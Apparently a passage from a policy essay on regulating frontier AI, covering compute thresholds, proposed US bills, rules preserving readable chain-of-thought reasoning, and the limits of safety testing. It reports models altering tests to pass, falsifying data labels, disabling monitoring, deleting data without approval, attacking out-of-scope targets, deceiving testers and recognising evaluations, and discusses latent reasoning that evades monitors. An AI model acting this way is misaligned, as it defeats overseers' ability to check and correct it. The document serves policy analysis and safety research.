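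The same disclosure is a bigger problem for plans that depend more heavily on compute. backslashN observes that many proposals for international agreements rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, on the assumption that nobody could build a dangerous model without one. If a state law sets its threshold in the wrong place, developers don't file some of the reports it was meant to collect, but the same mistake in an international agreement might let someone build the model it was meant to prevent.

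Caputo made a broader criticism in early 2025. He argued that pretraining, the first stage of training on huge amounts of text, might be reaching its limits, and that laws built on it would become less effective as developers turned to other methods. He was right that compute and capability could diverge, but pretraining has not obviously stalled. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in November 2026, and Kaplan published Anthropic's in reply. Loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls over time at both companies. Caputo also doubted that the EU threshold would capture newer training methods without a strained reading. The Act's recitals partly resolve this, since they count the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial data. The threshold still leaves out the computation a model uses after release,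 when it can improve its answers by reasoning for longer.

### Who can revise the number

The EU's threshold is easier to correct than California's. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary as technology develops, subject to objections from the European Parliament and the member states. A model above the threshold is also only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider can argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as the number of parameters, test results and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

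In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The bill originally let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. According to the California State Assembly analysis, amendments replaced that power with the yearly recommendations as part of narrowing the bill. If the legislature acted on the first recommendations as fast as it passed SB 53, a new threshold could become law in the autumn of 2027, two years after the original. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, a given capability would by then need about a thirty-sixth of the compute.

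Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as the threshold. One candidate is pretraining loss. Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike compute, loss reflects better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. But Kaplan sees drawbacks to using loss as a limit, and notes that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A law based on loss would also be tied more closely to one technique than the present laws are, because pretraining loss exists only for models that start by predicting data, while operations can be counted for any kind of training.

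### The American proposals of late 2026

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but three proposals would go well beyond the state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Of the three federal proposals described here, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the lightest. Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the July version, H.R. 9925, could become the nation's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for some of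 the harm their models cause, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The choice of rule matters more when a regulator can block or approve a model. Under SB 53, a poor definition leads to missing or unnecessary reports. Under a licensing law, it could keep a safer model off the market, as Standard 108 kept out replaceable bulbs. Much would depend on how predictable the regulator's decisions were. A regulator with broad discretion would not be legally bound to one technique, but developers might still copy the last design it approved.

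Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall almost fifteenfold in that time, so any fixed compute figure in those measures would be badly out of date when it took effect.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so requirements could still differ between states. Carmakers faced a similar problem in 1957, when states disagreed about whether to allow cars with four headlamps. An AI company that offers one model nationwide would probably find it easier to follow the strictest state's law everywhere, so one state's definitions could affect how the model is offered across the country.

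The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, comes closest to a design standard. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with one of several listed "precursor" traits. Because the list describes the product itself, a developer could not avoid the ban by showing good results in a safety test. Whether the law restricted methods would depend on how the traits were worded. A ban on a technique would also exclude its safe uses, while a ban on a dangerous ability would let developers build systems without that ability however they liked. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) argues that the bill would cover existing systems, which, if correct, would mean its drafters have already had trouble separating the systems they fear from the ones people use.

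In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The wait is a different kind of rule, a procedure standard that fixes only a period of time, so it would apply equally to any architecture. NHTSA happens to require 60 days' notice for a new headlamp bulb, but its procedure also gives the agency a deadline and set grounds for refusal. A waiting period for AI would need similar detail about what evaluators do with the time and what finding would extend it. It would also need a definition of "much stronger", which again raises the problem of choosing a measure.

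## Rules on how a model may reason

SB 53 and the EU AI Act let developers choose a model's architecture. Some AI safety researchers want to narrow that choice by requiring advanced models to reason in text that people can read. These researchers want to hold back reasoning without readable text, at least until overseers have another way to follow it, whereas the officials who kept the sealed beam never set out to suppress better headlamps.

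### Written and unwritten reasoning

A language model converts a question into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through a fixed series of layers to produce one token. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that even the best models can't solve a complex problem in one such pass, so they write down an intermediate result, read it back in and continue. That text is the model's chain of thought. In latent reasoning, which researchers often call "neuralese", the model does the same kind of extended work in its activations without writing it down.

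A measure called opaque serial depth shows how much unwritten reasoning an architecture allows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined it in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) as, roughly, the longest chain of computing steps that doesn't pass through anything a person can interpret. Suppose a model has 100 layers and produces 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and count each layer as one step:

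| Architecture | Longest chain of steps with nothing readable in it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 100 |
| Looped model that runs every layer twice for each token | 200 |
| Model that passes its final activations from each token to the next | 1,000,000 |

The ordinary model can also take a million steps in total, but any chain of more than 100 steps has to pass through a written token, whereas the last architecture can run all million steps without one.

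A model's written reasoning is informative partly because models learn to write by predicting human writing, so the words should mean roughly what they mean to people. Models also need to reason in text to solve hard problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by more than 40 researchers, including some from rival laboratories, calls monitoring this text a fragile opportunity for safety. In one experiment, a model that was supposed to repair software wrote that it would "fudge" the test, then altered the test instead. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that in almost every setting studied, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers.

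However, a model's written reasoning may leave out things that influenced its answer, and it is little help against harm that the model can do without complex reasoning.

The question became urgent in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with looped layers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if this was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry" (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered that the depth of its models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would put Astra near the second row of the table and far from the third. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might follow the precedent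 and extend it.

The red line Adler described was a norm, and no law or binding agreement contained it. It was much like the industry consensus that spread the sealed beam before most states had written the design into law.

### Four versions of the rule

The strictest rule is a ban on latent-reasoning models. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a discussion on an AI safety forum, one participant argues that developers should commit to not training them. This is a design standard because it excludes an architecture regardless of its results.

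The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a milder recommendation in its January 2026 brief, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The brief recommends that developers, all else equal, prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning "until interpretability methods can provide similar levels of insight". Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model, so the Forum means tools that would let overseers read the activations directly. The brief adds that other considerations may override its advice. The recommendation is a design standard in form, but it is voluntary and has an end condition.

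*Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, calls for companies to report the opaque serial depth of their models and have outsiders verify the figures. The proposal would not forbid any architecture. The outsiders would not need to see the architecture, because interviews with staff could be enough if employees also had a way to report false statements made to the outsiders. Companies would also share evidence on how well people can monitor the models, perhaps every six months, and publish a policy on how they trade performance against readability. The policy requirement is a management-based rule, since each company writes its own policy.

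Redwood's proposal also sets its threshold by capability rather than by a fixed amount of compute. It covers any general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only for research. The threshold therefore rises as public models improve, but someone has to measure capability to apply it.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who started the forum discussion, proposed a performance standard. Developers would agree to use a model internally only if it can't carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even when testers try hard to bring out its abilities. The monitor could read the chain of thought, the activations or anything else the developer relies on in practice. A developer whose model failed this test could improve its monitoring or undo the change that had made the model harder to monitor. Hubinger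 suggested starting with a joint statement from the companies, or a transparency measure, before any full ban.

Two hypothetical models show how the proposals differ. One reasons in its activations, but its developer has a tool that translates them reliably. The other has an ordinary architecture, but its written reasoning has become too garbled to follow.

| Proposal | Kind of rule | Could a developer use the latent model with a reliable translator? | Could a developer use the ordinary model with garbled text? |
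|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on latent reasoning | Design standard | No | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum's preference | Voluntary design standard with an end condition | Yes, once the translator gives similar insight | Yes, but the Forum wants developers to count the lost readability against it |
| Redwood Research's reports | Reporting duty and management-based rule | Yes, after reporting a high depth and the evidence from the translator | Yes, after reporting a low depth and the evidence of garbling |
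| Hubinger's test | Performance standard | Yes, if the monitor catches sabotage | Only if the monitor can catch sabotage without the text |

If the purpose is oversight, the ban gives the wrong result in both cases. But the table assumes everyone knows that the translator is reliable and the text is garbled, and supporters of a ban doubt that developers will find this out in time.

### Who would have to agree

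Any of these versions could be an agreement among companies, a national law or a treaty. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report by Delaney, Guest and Araujo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats the problem as one of coordination. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept their models' reasoning readable, but each developer fears that a rival will stop doing so and gain an advantage.

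How much coordination is necessary depends on the "monitorability tax", which is the cost to a developer of keeping its models monitorable, compared with the benefit to society. If the tax is close to zero, a voluntary agreement may hold. If it is large, a company that keeps its promise loses business to one that doesn't, so governments would have to enforce the rule, and perhaps agree on it internationally.

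Estimates of the tax vary widely. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power, which would make the ordinary model two to ten times as expensive to run. A commenter on the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* read one recent paper on looped models as showing only about a 30 percent gain in speed. A company might give up a 30 percent gain in speed to keep a promise, but it seems unlikely to accept ten times its rivals' costs for long.

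OpenAI uses the same term for the extra computing power needed to make a model easier to monitor without changing its architecture. A small model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. A rule about architecture would still let a company choose the larger, less readable model.

Whatever the size of the tax, Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers publish how monitorable their models are, that governments prepare ways to verify compliance, and that outside researchers work on controlling the next generation of architectures in case efforts to keep the present one fail. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators for developers to disclose, covering how natural and faithful the reasoning is and how much it helps a monitor. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI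 and Google DeepMind found that none of them discloses all four.

### The argument for deliberate lock-in

In Arthur's model of competing technologies, a technology that nobody adopts does not improve. This is usually seen as a drawback of lock-in, but supporters of a ban on latent reasoning, which takes place in a model's activations instead of in text, want to keep it from improving. Written reasoning has the lead now. If a leading company trained its best models to reason in activations, its engineers would build software and training methods around the new architecture and learn to make it cheaper, and rivals would copy them.

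The forum participant who favors a ban gives a practical reason to act before that happens. Under Hubinger's test, the argument about whether a model is safe enough begins after the company has paid for it and many employees have spent months on it. Those employees then have a reason to find the monitoring good enough. Retraining the model with a different architecture would be extremely expensive, so the company would probably settle for a partial fix. A rule on architecture makes the company decide before it trains the model, when changing the design is still cheap.

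Hubinger replied that it is easier to persuade a company to drop a technique once there is clear evidence that it makes models harder to monitor. That is true if the evidence comes early. The same participant worried that latent reasoning might make little difference in the first model and instead speed up the growth of unwritten reasoning from one model to the next. Developers would then need several generations to notice the trend, and by then they might be too committed to latent reasoning to drop it. Nobody has yet shown which of these will happen. The uncertainty favors some restraint now, because a company can adopt a new architecture later more easily than it can abandon one it depends on.

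Coglianese and Lazer's criteria also give some support to a design standard here. There is no agreed measure of how well people can monitor a model, which counts against a performance standard, and the leading developers mostly use the same basic architecture, the transformer. But AI plainly fails their other condition, that the technology changes little over the years.

The rule might also improve research. The 1977 scrubber requirement led inventors to make scrubbers cheaper to run rather than more effective. A requirement for readable reasoning would likewise reward engineers who make readable reasoning cheaper, but the rule's supporters hope for that result. In *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a forum post about the report, a member of the policy institute's team asks for such work because it would shrink the monitorability tax and make every kind of agreement easier to keep.

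Experts are also unsure about such policies. The post's author still thinks written reasoning is probably worth preserving, but sees a real risk that policy will backfire and considers the project less of a clear win than when the team began. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, the 2025 joint paper's lead author said that a move to latent reasoning is probably the most worrying threat to monitoring, but that most policies to prevent it involve complex trade-offs.

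### Where to draw the line

A ban on latent reasoning would have to define it, which is difficult because latent reasoning is a matter of degree. Every language model does some reasoning in its activations before it writes a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that reusing layers does not by itself suppress the written reasoning. Reusing layers adds computation before the next token, as does making the model bigger. A model with 32 layers that runs each layer twice is about as deep as one with 64 layers that runs each layer once. A law against looped layers would ban only the first, even though the two would be equally hard to oversee.

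A company that wants a deeper ordinary model has to train one, but it may be able to deepen a finished looped model by increasing the number of loops, with little or no extra training. Some researchers therefore described Astra's depth as a dial that OpenAI could turn up under competitive pressure. A rule would have to cover the depth at which a company could run the model as well as the depth it currently uses.

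A rule could limit depth directly without naming any technique, but it is unclear what the limit should be. The post on Astra's architecture cites the researcher Fabien Roger, whose definition of a model that relies mainly on text permits up to 100,000 operations in a row with nothing written. A pass through GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, takes about 400 operations (each layer counts as several), so a model of that depth could loop 250 times and still qualify. The post also reports that another researcher, Geoffrey Irving, had asked specialists in the mathematics of computation, who so far agreed that a limit on depth achieves little unless it is very low.

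One experimental estimate supports Irving. It suggests that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of the tasks it can do without writing anything down. If so, doubling the number of layers would lengthen those tasks about sixfold, since

2^(ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3) ≈ 6.2

The post gives the exact figure with little confidence and predicts that extra loops will add less than extra layers. Still, "within a factor of two" may be a looser limit than it sounds.

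The most careful definition so far comes from Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, who wrote it at Redwood Research to make such reports possible. A written token counts as readable in their measure if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce such tokens by imitating material that people can understand, which includes computer code and images.
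- Nobody has since added new symbols or continuous values to what the model can write at that point.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

A company can calculate the measure before training, from the architecture and the plans for training and using the model, which is a large advantage over any test of a finished model. Sheffield and colleagues found that among models with public weights, depth has grown slowly in recent years, mostly in line with the number of layers. A limit somewhat above present depths would therefore not restrict ordinary development for some time, but it would rule out architectures like the one in the last row of the first table.

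But the measure classifies text by its origin and doesn't assess its clarity. Ordinary training after the first stage never changes the classification, even if it makes the reasoning illegible. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation because it keeps the measure easy to apply, and they recommend using it alongside direct tests of monitorability. A legislature that wrote the depth figure into law without those tests would lose that safeguard.

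New architectures can also be hard to classify as transparent or opaque. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts a block of text and refines it over several rounds, instead of writing one token after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that the model keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary chain of thought, although later models of this kind might not. A rule requiring models to write token by token would exclude DiffusionGemma without improving oversight.

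### When the text becomes less useful

Under a rule that requires written reasoning, a model can keep writing out its reasoning even as the text becomes less useful for monitoring, much as people who followed NIST's old advice chose passwords that met the requirements but were easy to guess. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on a model's architecture, although OpenAI says that preserving the ability to monitor is a core goal of its research.

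*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives evidence from two companies. Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI found in late 2025 that training at the scale of the time did not appear to make its models meaningfully harder to monitor, but within a year the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra proved harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

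These findings weaken the case for a rule that protects only the architecture, but they don't remove it, because a model that can do somewhat more without writing out its reasoning still has to write when the problem is hard enough. A deep latent architecture could remove that need.

A strict rule might also block better oversight. Some researchers think developers should check and reward the steps of a model's reasoning, so that it learns to work in ways people approve of. The Frontier Model Forum generally advises against training the chain of thought for its appearance, because the text might then stop reflecting what the model does. But it concedes that further research could show that supervising the steps is better, even if it makes monitoring harder. A company that had followed the Forum's advice voluntarily could then change its training at once, while one bound by a statute would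 have to wait for the legislature to amend it.

A ban that covered research models would also leave overseers with no advanced latent-reasoning models on which to develop their tools, much as NHTSA had no American record of lamps that nobody could sell there. The tools would then improve more slowly, so the reason for the ban would last longer.

### Whether a substitute is ready

The leading candidate to replace written reasoning is a method that translates a model's activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which uses two copies of the model being studied. One copy learns to describe a set of activations in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction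 as accurate as possible, so the description has to contain information about the activations.

This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, but they still read as plausible and became more informative as training went on. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, even in its written reasoning. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

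A developer gets no credit for such a tool under the depth measure, which depends on how the model computes and not on what overseers can read from outside. Descriptions trained in this way would not count as readable even if the model passed its own reasoning through them. Sheffield and colleagues have a sound reason for excluding them, because heavy training to pack activations into words could turn the words into a code. But a legal limit based on the measure would stay as strict even if researchers solved that problem.

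According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely, which proved difficult, to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Translating activations into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Lindsey also says the decline in written reasoning makes such tools more urgent.

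The Forum's condition was therefore still unmet in December 2026, ten months after its brief. That is a good reason to avoid large increases in depth for now, but a weaker reason for a permanent ban, because translation already reveals some things that written reasoning leaves out, and written reasoning is becoming less useful.

The Forum did not name anyone to decide when tools for interpreting latent reasoning give "similar levels of insight" to reading text. Its preference is a voluntary norm, so each developer decides, and those that would save the most from latent reasoning have the strongest reason to declare the tools ready. An outside judge would face pressure to declare them not ready if monitoring firms and company safety teams had by then built their work around reading text, since some of them would lose by the change.

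## Whether AI safety can be written as a performance test

A rule about how a model reasons limits harm only indirectly. A legislature could instead set a limit on the harm itself and leave the method to developers, as the headlamp tables did for glare. Such a rule needs a reliable test, and AI tests measure some faults far better than others.

### A limit on guessing

Language models sometimes give a confident wrong answer when they don't know a fact. Suppose a law allowed a model to guess on at most 10 percent of the questions it cannot answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from a company that compares AI models, already includes such a measure:

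guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The table applies the rule to rates the company published in autumn 2026 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Developer | Effort | Guessing rate | Under a 10% limit |
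|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% | Passes |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% | Fails |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% | Fails |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% | Fails |

The rule lets developers choose their method. A developer could train the model to decline when it is unsure, have a second model check each answer, or use a new architecture. Developers can also improve quickly on this measure. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

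But a model can also pass by declining more questions. If it declines a question it would have got wrong, it gives one fewer wrong answer. Declining one it would have got right also lowers the rate, because it increases the number of questions the model hasn't answered correctly. A model that declined everything would score zero. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results from September, the lowest rate, 1 percent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

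The rule can even penalize learning. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right, gets 50 wrong and declines 450. Its rate is 10 percent, because it answered 50 of the 500 questions it didn't get right. Its developer then teaches it 100 of the answers it used to decline. It now gets 600 right and still gets 50 wrong, but it fails because its rate has risen to 50 ÷ 400, or 12.5 percent.

A better rule would cap wrong answers as a share of all questions and require a minimum share of right ones. Artificial Analysis combines the two in a net score that adds right answers, subtracts wrong ones and ignores refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, and Claude Opus 5.5 has 48. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Carbon gets about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong, and Opus about 65 and 17. A user who can't check the answers is safer with Carbon, even though Opus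 gets more right.

A legislature would also have to settle seemingly minor details such as the effort setting, which can change a result. The rates in the table come from different settings. GPT-6 Astra's net score in September was 44 at high effort and 43 at the next setting up. A one-point difference could change the result for Carbon, which misses the limit by one point. The law could name a setting, or it could require a model to pass at every setting its developer sells, much as NHTSA's adaptive-beam test covers ranges of speed and curve.

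Chance matters at that margin too. Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A model like Carbon would fail to answer about 2,500 of them correctly, and chance alone could move its rate by about 1.2 points either way. The company also removed some questions in October 2026 because they had become too easy, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59 percent and GPT-6 Astra's earlier 51 percent are not strictly comparable.

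None of these problems is serious enough to rule out a limit on guessing. Wrong answers are common, a computer can grade answers cheaply, and there is little sign that developers have trained their models on the published questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

### Failures too rare to see

Guessing happens so often that a few thousand questions are enough to measure it. Sabotage might happen only once in 10,000 tasks, so a tester might never see it, but it could still do great harm if a model carries out millions of tasks.

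Statisticians have a simple way to interpret a test with no failures, called the rule of three. If a model fails each trial with probability p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident, the tester finds the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n when p is small

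The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The costs below exclude grading and are based on an assumed $3.26 a trial, which was GPT-6 Astra's cost per task on Artificial Analysis's main index in September.

| Trials with no failure | Failure rate is probably below | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | About $1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About $10,000 |
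| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About $98,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About $9.8 million |

A large developer could easily afford 30,000 short trials, but a rule that allowed no failures would often reject safe models. A model that fails once in 100,000 tasks is ten times safer than a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires, but it would have about a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. If the regulator allowed one failure in about 47,000 trials, the assurance would be the same and the chance of wrongly rejecting that model would fall to about 8 percent.

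Making the trials resemble real use is harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes an ambitious attempt. The company took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had GPT-6 Astra produce the next turn in each. A monitor flagged 34 of the results as serious, in categories such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without approval. It flagged none at the highest level, which covers actions that seem to be part of a broader harmful plan.

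By the rule of three, the rate of actions at the highest level is below about 1 in 18,000. If the monitor misses half of such actions, the upper limit rises to about 1 in 9,000. Another model simulated the software tools' responses, and the tasks came from OpenAI staff, so the company treats the results mainly as evidence about internal use.

Small changes to a test can also greatly change the failure rate. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. The model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or about 1 in 590. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, the model falsified none in 20,000 runs. A tester who used only the second prompt would have put the rate below 1 in 6,600.

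The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar difference in simulated hacking challenges. GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. More trials would make both rates more precise but would not show which prompt is closer to what users write.

Attackers make the problem worse because they choose the conditions. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of hidden instructions planted in material such as web pages. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 1,000 times would have about an 88 percent chance of at least one success. A real attacker can also learn from each failure. For deliberate misuse, a regulator therefore needs to know how long a model resists a determined attacker, which an average rate doesn't show.

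### Models that can recognize a test

Even a very large test can mislead if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen deliberately programmed its diesel cars to do this. In AI models, evaluation awareness, the ability to detect that they are being tested, can develop in training without anyone intending it. A ban on "defeat devices" would therefore do little, because there may be no separate software to find and no engineer who wrote it.

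Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at its second-highest effort setting, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, the figure was 50.6 percent. Apollo had only three days for its tests. It concluded that low rates of misbehavior in them were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning how well its aims match what its developers intend.

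The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz's review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), suggests assuming that, without a change of course, later Astra models will always detect when they are being evaluated. That goes beyond the evidence, but a regulator could not safely assume the opposite.

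A pass on a safety test is harder to interpret if the model may have known it was being tested, as one disputed result shows. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking problems and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4 percent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the situation was contrived and that Astra probably recognized it as a test. But according to OpenAI, Astra mostly wondered whether the task was deliberately impossible, while Sol also speculated about the planted target and often attacked anyway. Awareness of the test alone therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two models. Astra probably did improve, but this result is only weak evidence of what it would do when it saw no sign of a test.

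Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI noted that GPT-6 Astra often considered whether the hacking challenges were simulated, and sometimes spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only because it knew the targets were fake, the test overstated the danger. But AISI added that other companies' models had wrongly described real environments as simulated before going beyond their assignments.

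Models are less likely to show awareness of being tested when the tests are more realistic. Anthropic rewrote scenarios in Petri, its tool for automated alignment tests, to make them more plausible, and added a program that screens for realism. In a trial on ten models, both changes had this effect. OpenAI measures realism directly by asking another model to pick the real record from a pair. The model mistakenly picked the simulated record 42.6 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected if it could not tell them apart.

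Realistic scenarios lose their value if developers can train models on them, which is a problem for a legal test with published conditions. A regulator could publish how it builds scenarios but keep the scenarios secret. Developers would then have to trust that the set was fair.

### Benchmarks that wear out

A headlamp test from 1968 can still measure glare today, but AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, can stop being useful within a year or two as models learn the answers or the problems become too easy.

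SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, was a leading measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, as the research group Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Suppose a law had required a score of 95 percent on a benchmark where a tenth of the tests reject correct work. A model that solved every problem properly would score about 90 percent and fail, while one that had memorized the expected answers could pass.

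Tests of dangerous abilities become outdated just as fast. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company worried that the model had seen the material before, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a harder test, Zero Energy, in which a model must find its own way into a simulated company network that has no deliberately planted weakness. AISI had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in five hours (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test.

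METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes the same difficulty in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). It rates models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Public models reached up to 27 hours on its new tasks. That figure was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, whereas NHTSA took almost nine years to amend its headlamp rule for adaptive beams. If the doubling continues, a comparable test in late 2027 will need tasks that take a skilled person 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, and someone has to write those tasks, have people attempt them and check the results.

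The usual way of scoring can also hide the failures that matter most for safety. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. A safety rule should normally apply to the worst performance, because a user who gets a bad answer gains nothing from the good one the model gave someone else. Most of the errors involved visual perception, so the gap may differ for other kinds of task.

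It also matters who runs the test. After OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it changed several of the benchmark figures it had published. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that in some cases Astra's numbers rose and those of Anthropic's models fell. There may be innocent reasons, and OpenAI later corrected its scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test wrongly. But if a law attached a penalty or a sales ban to such a figure, someone other than the developer would also have to produce it.

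### When a test stopped a release

Despite these problems, companies already use tests to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. The model was nearly ready, and OpenAI's rivals were releasing models every few weeks.

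Outside tests can change a model too. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers biological risks. With one layer of safeguards switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new variant that refused all of these requests. Variants with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the new variant repaired a backup layer of protection. The work took 18 days from first access to final report, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

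These cases suggest that a regulator can usually learn more from a failed test than from a pass. If a model deceives its testers even though it may suspect a test, the regulator has good reason to expect problems outside the test too. A pass could mean that the model is safe, that the scenarios missed a fault, or that the model recognized them as tests. A law could therefore block a model that fails without treating a pass as proof of safety.

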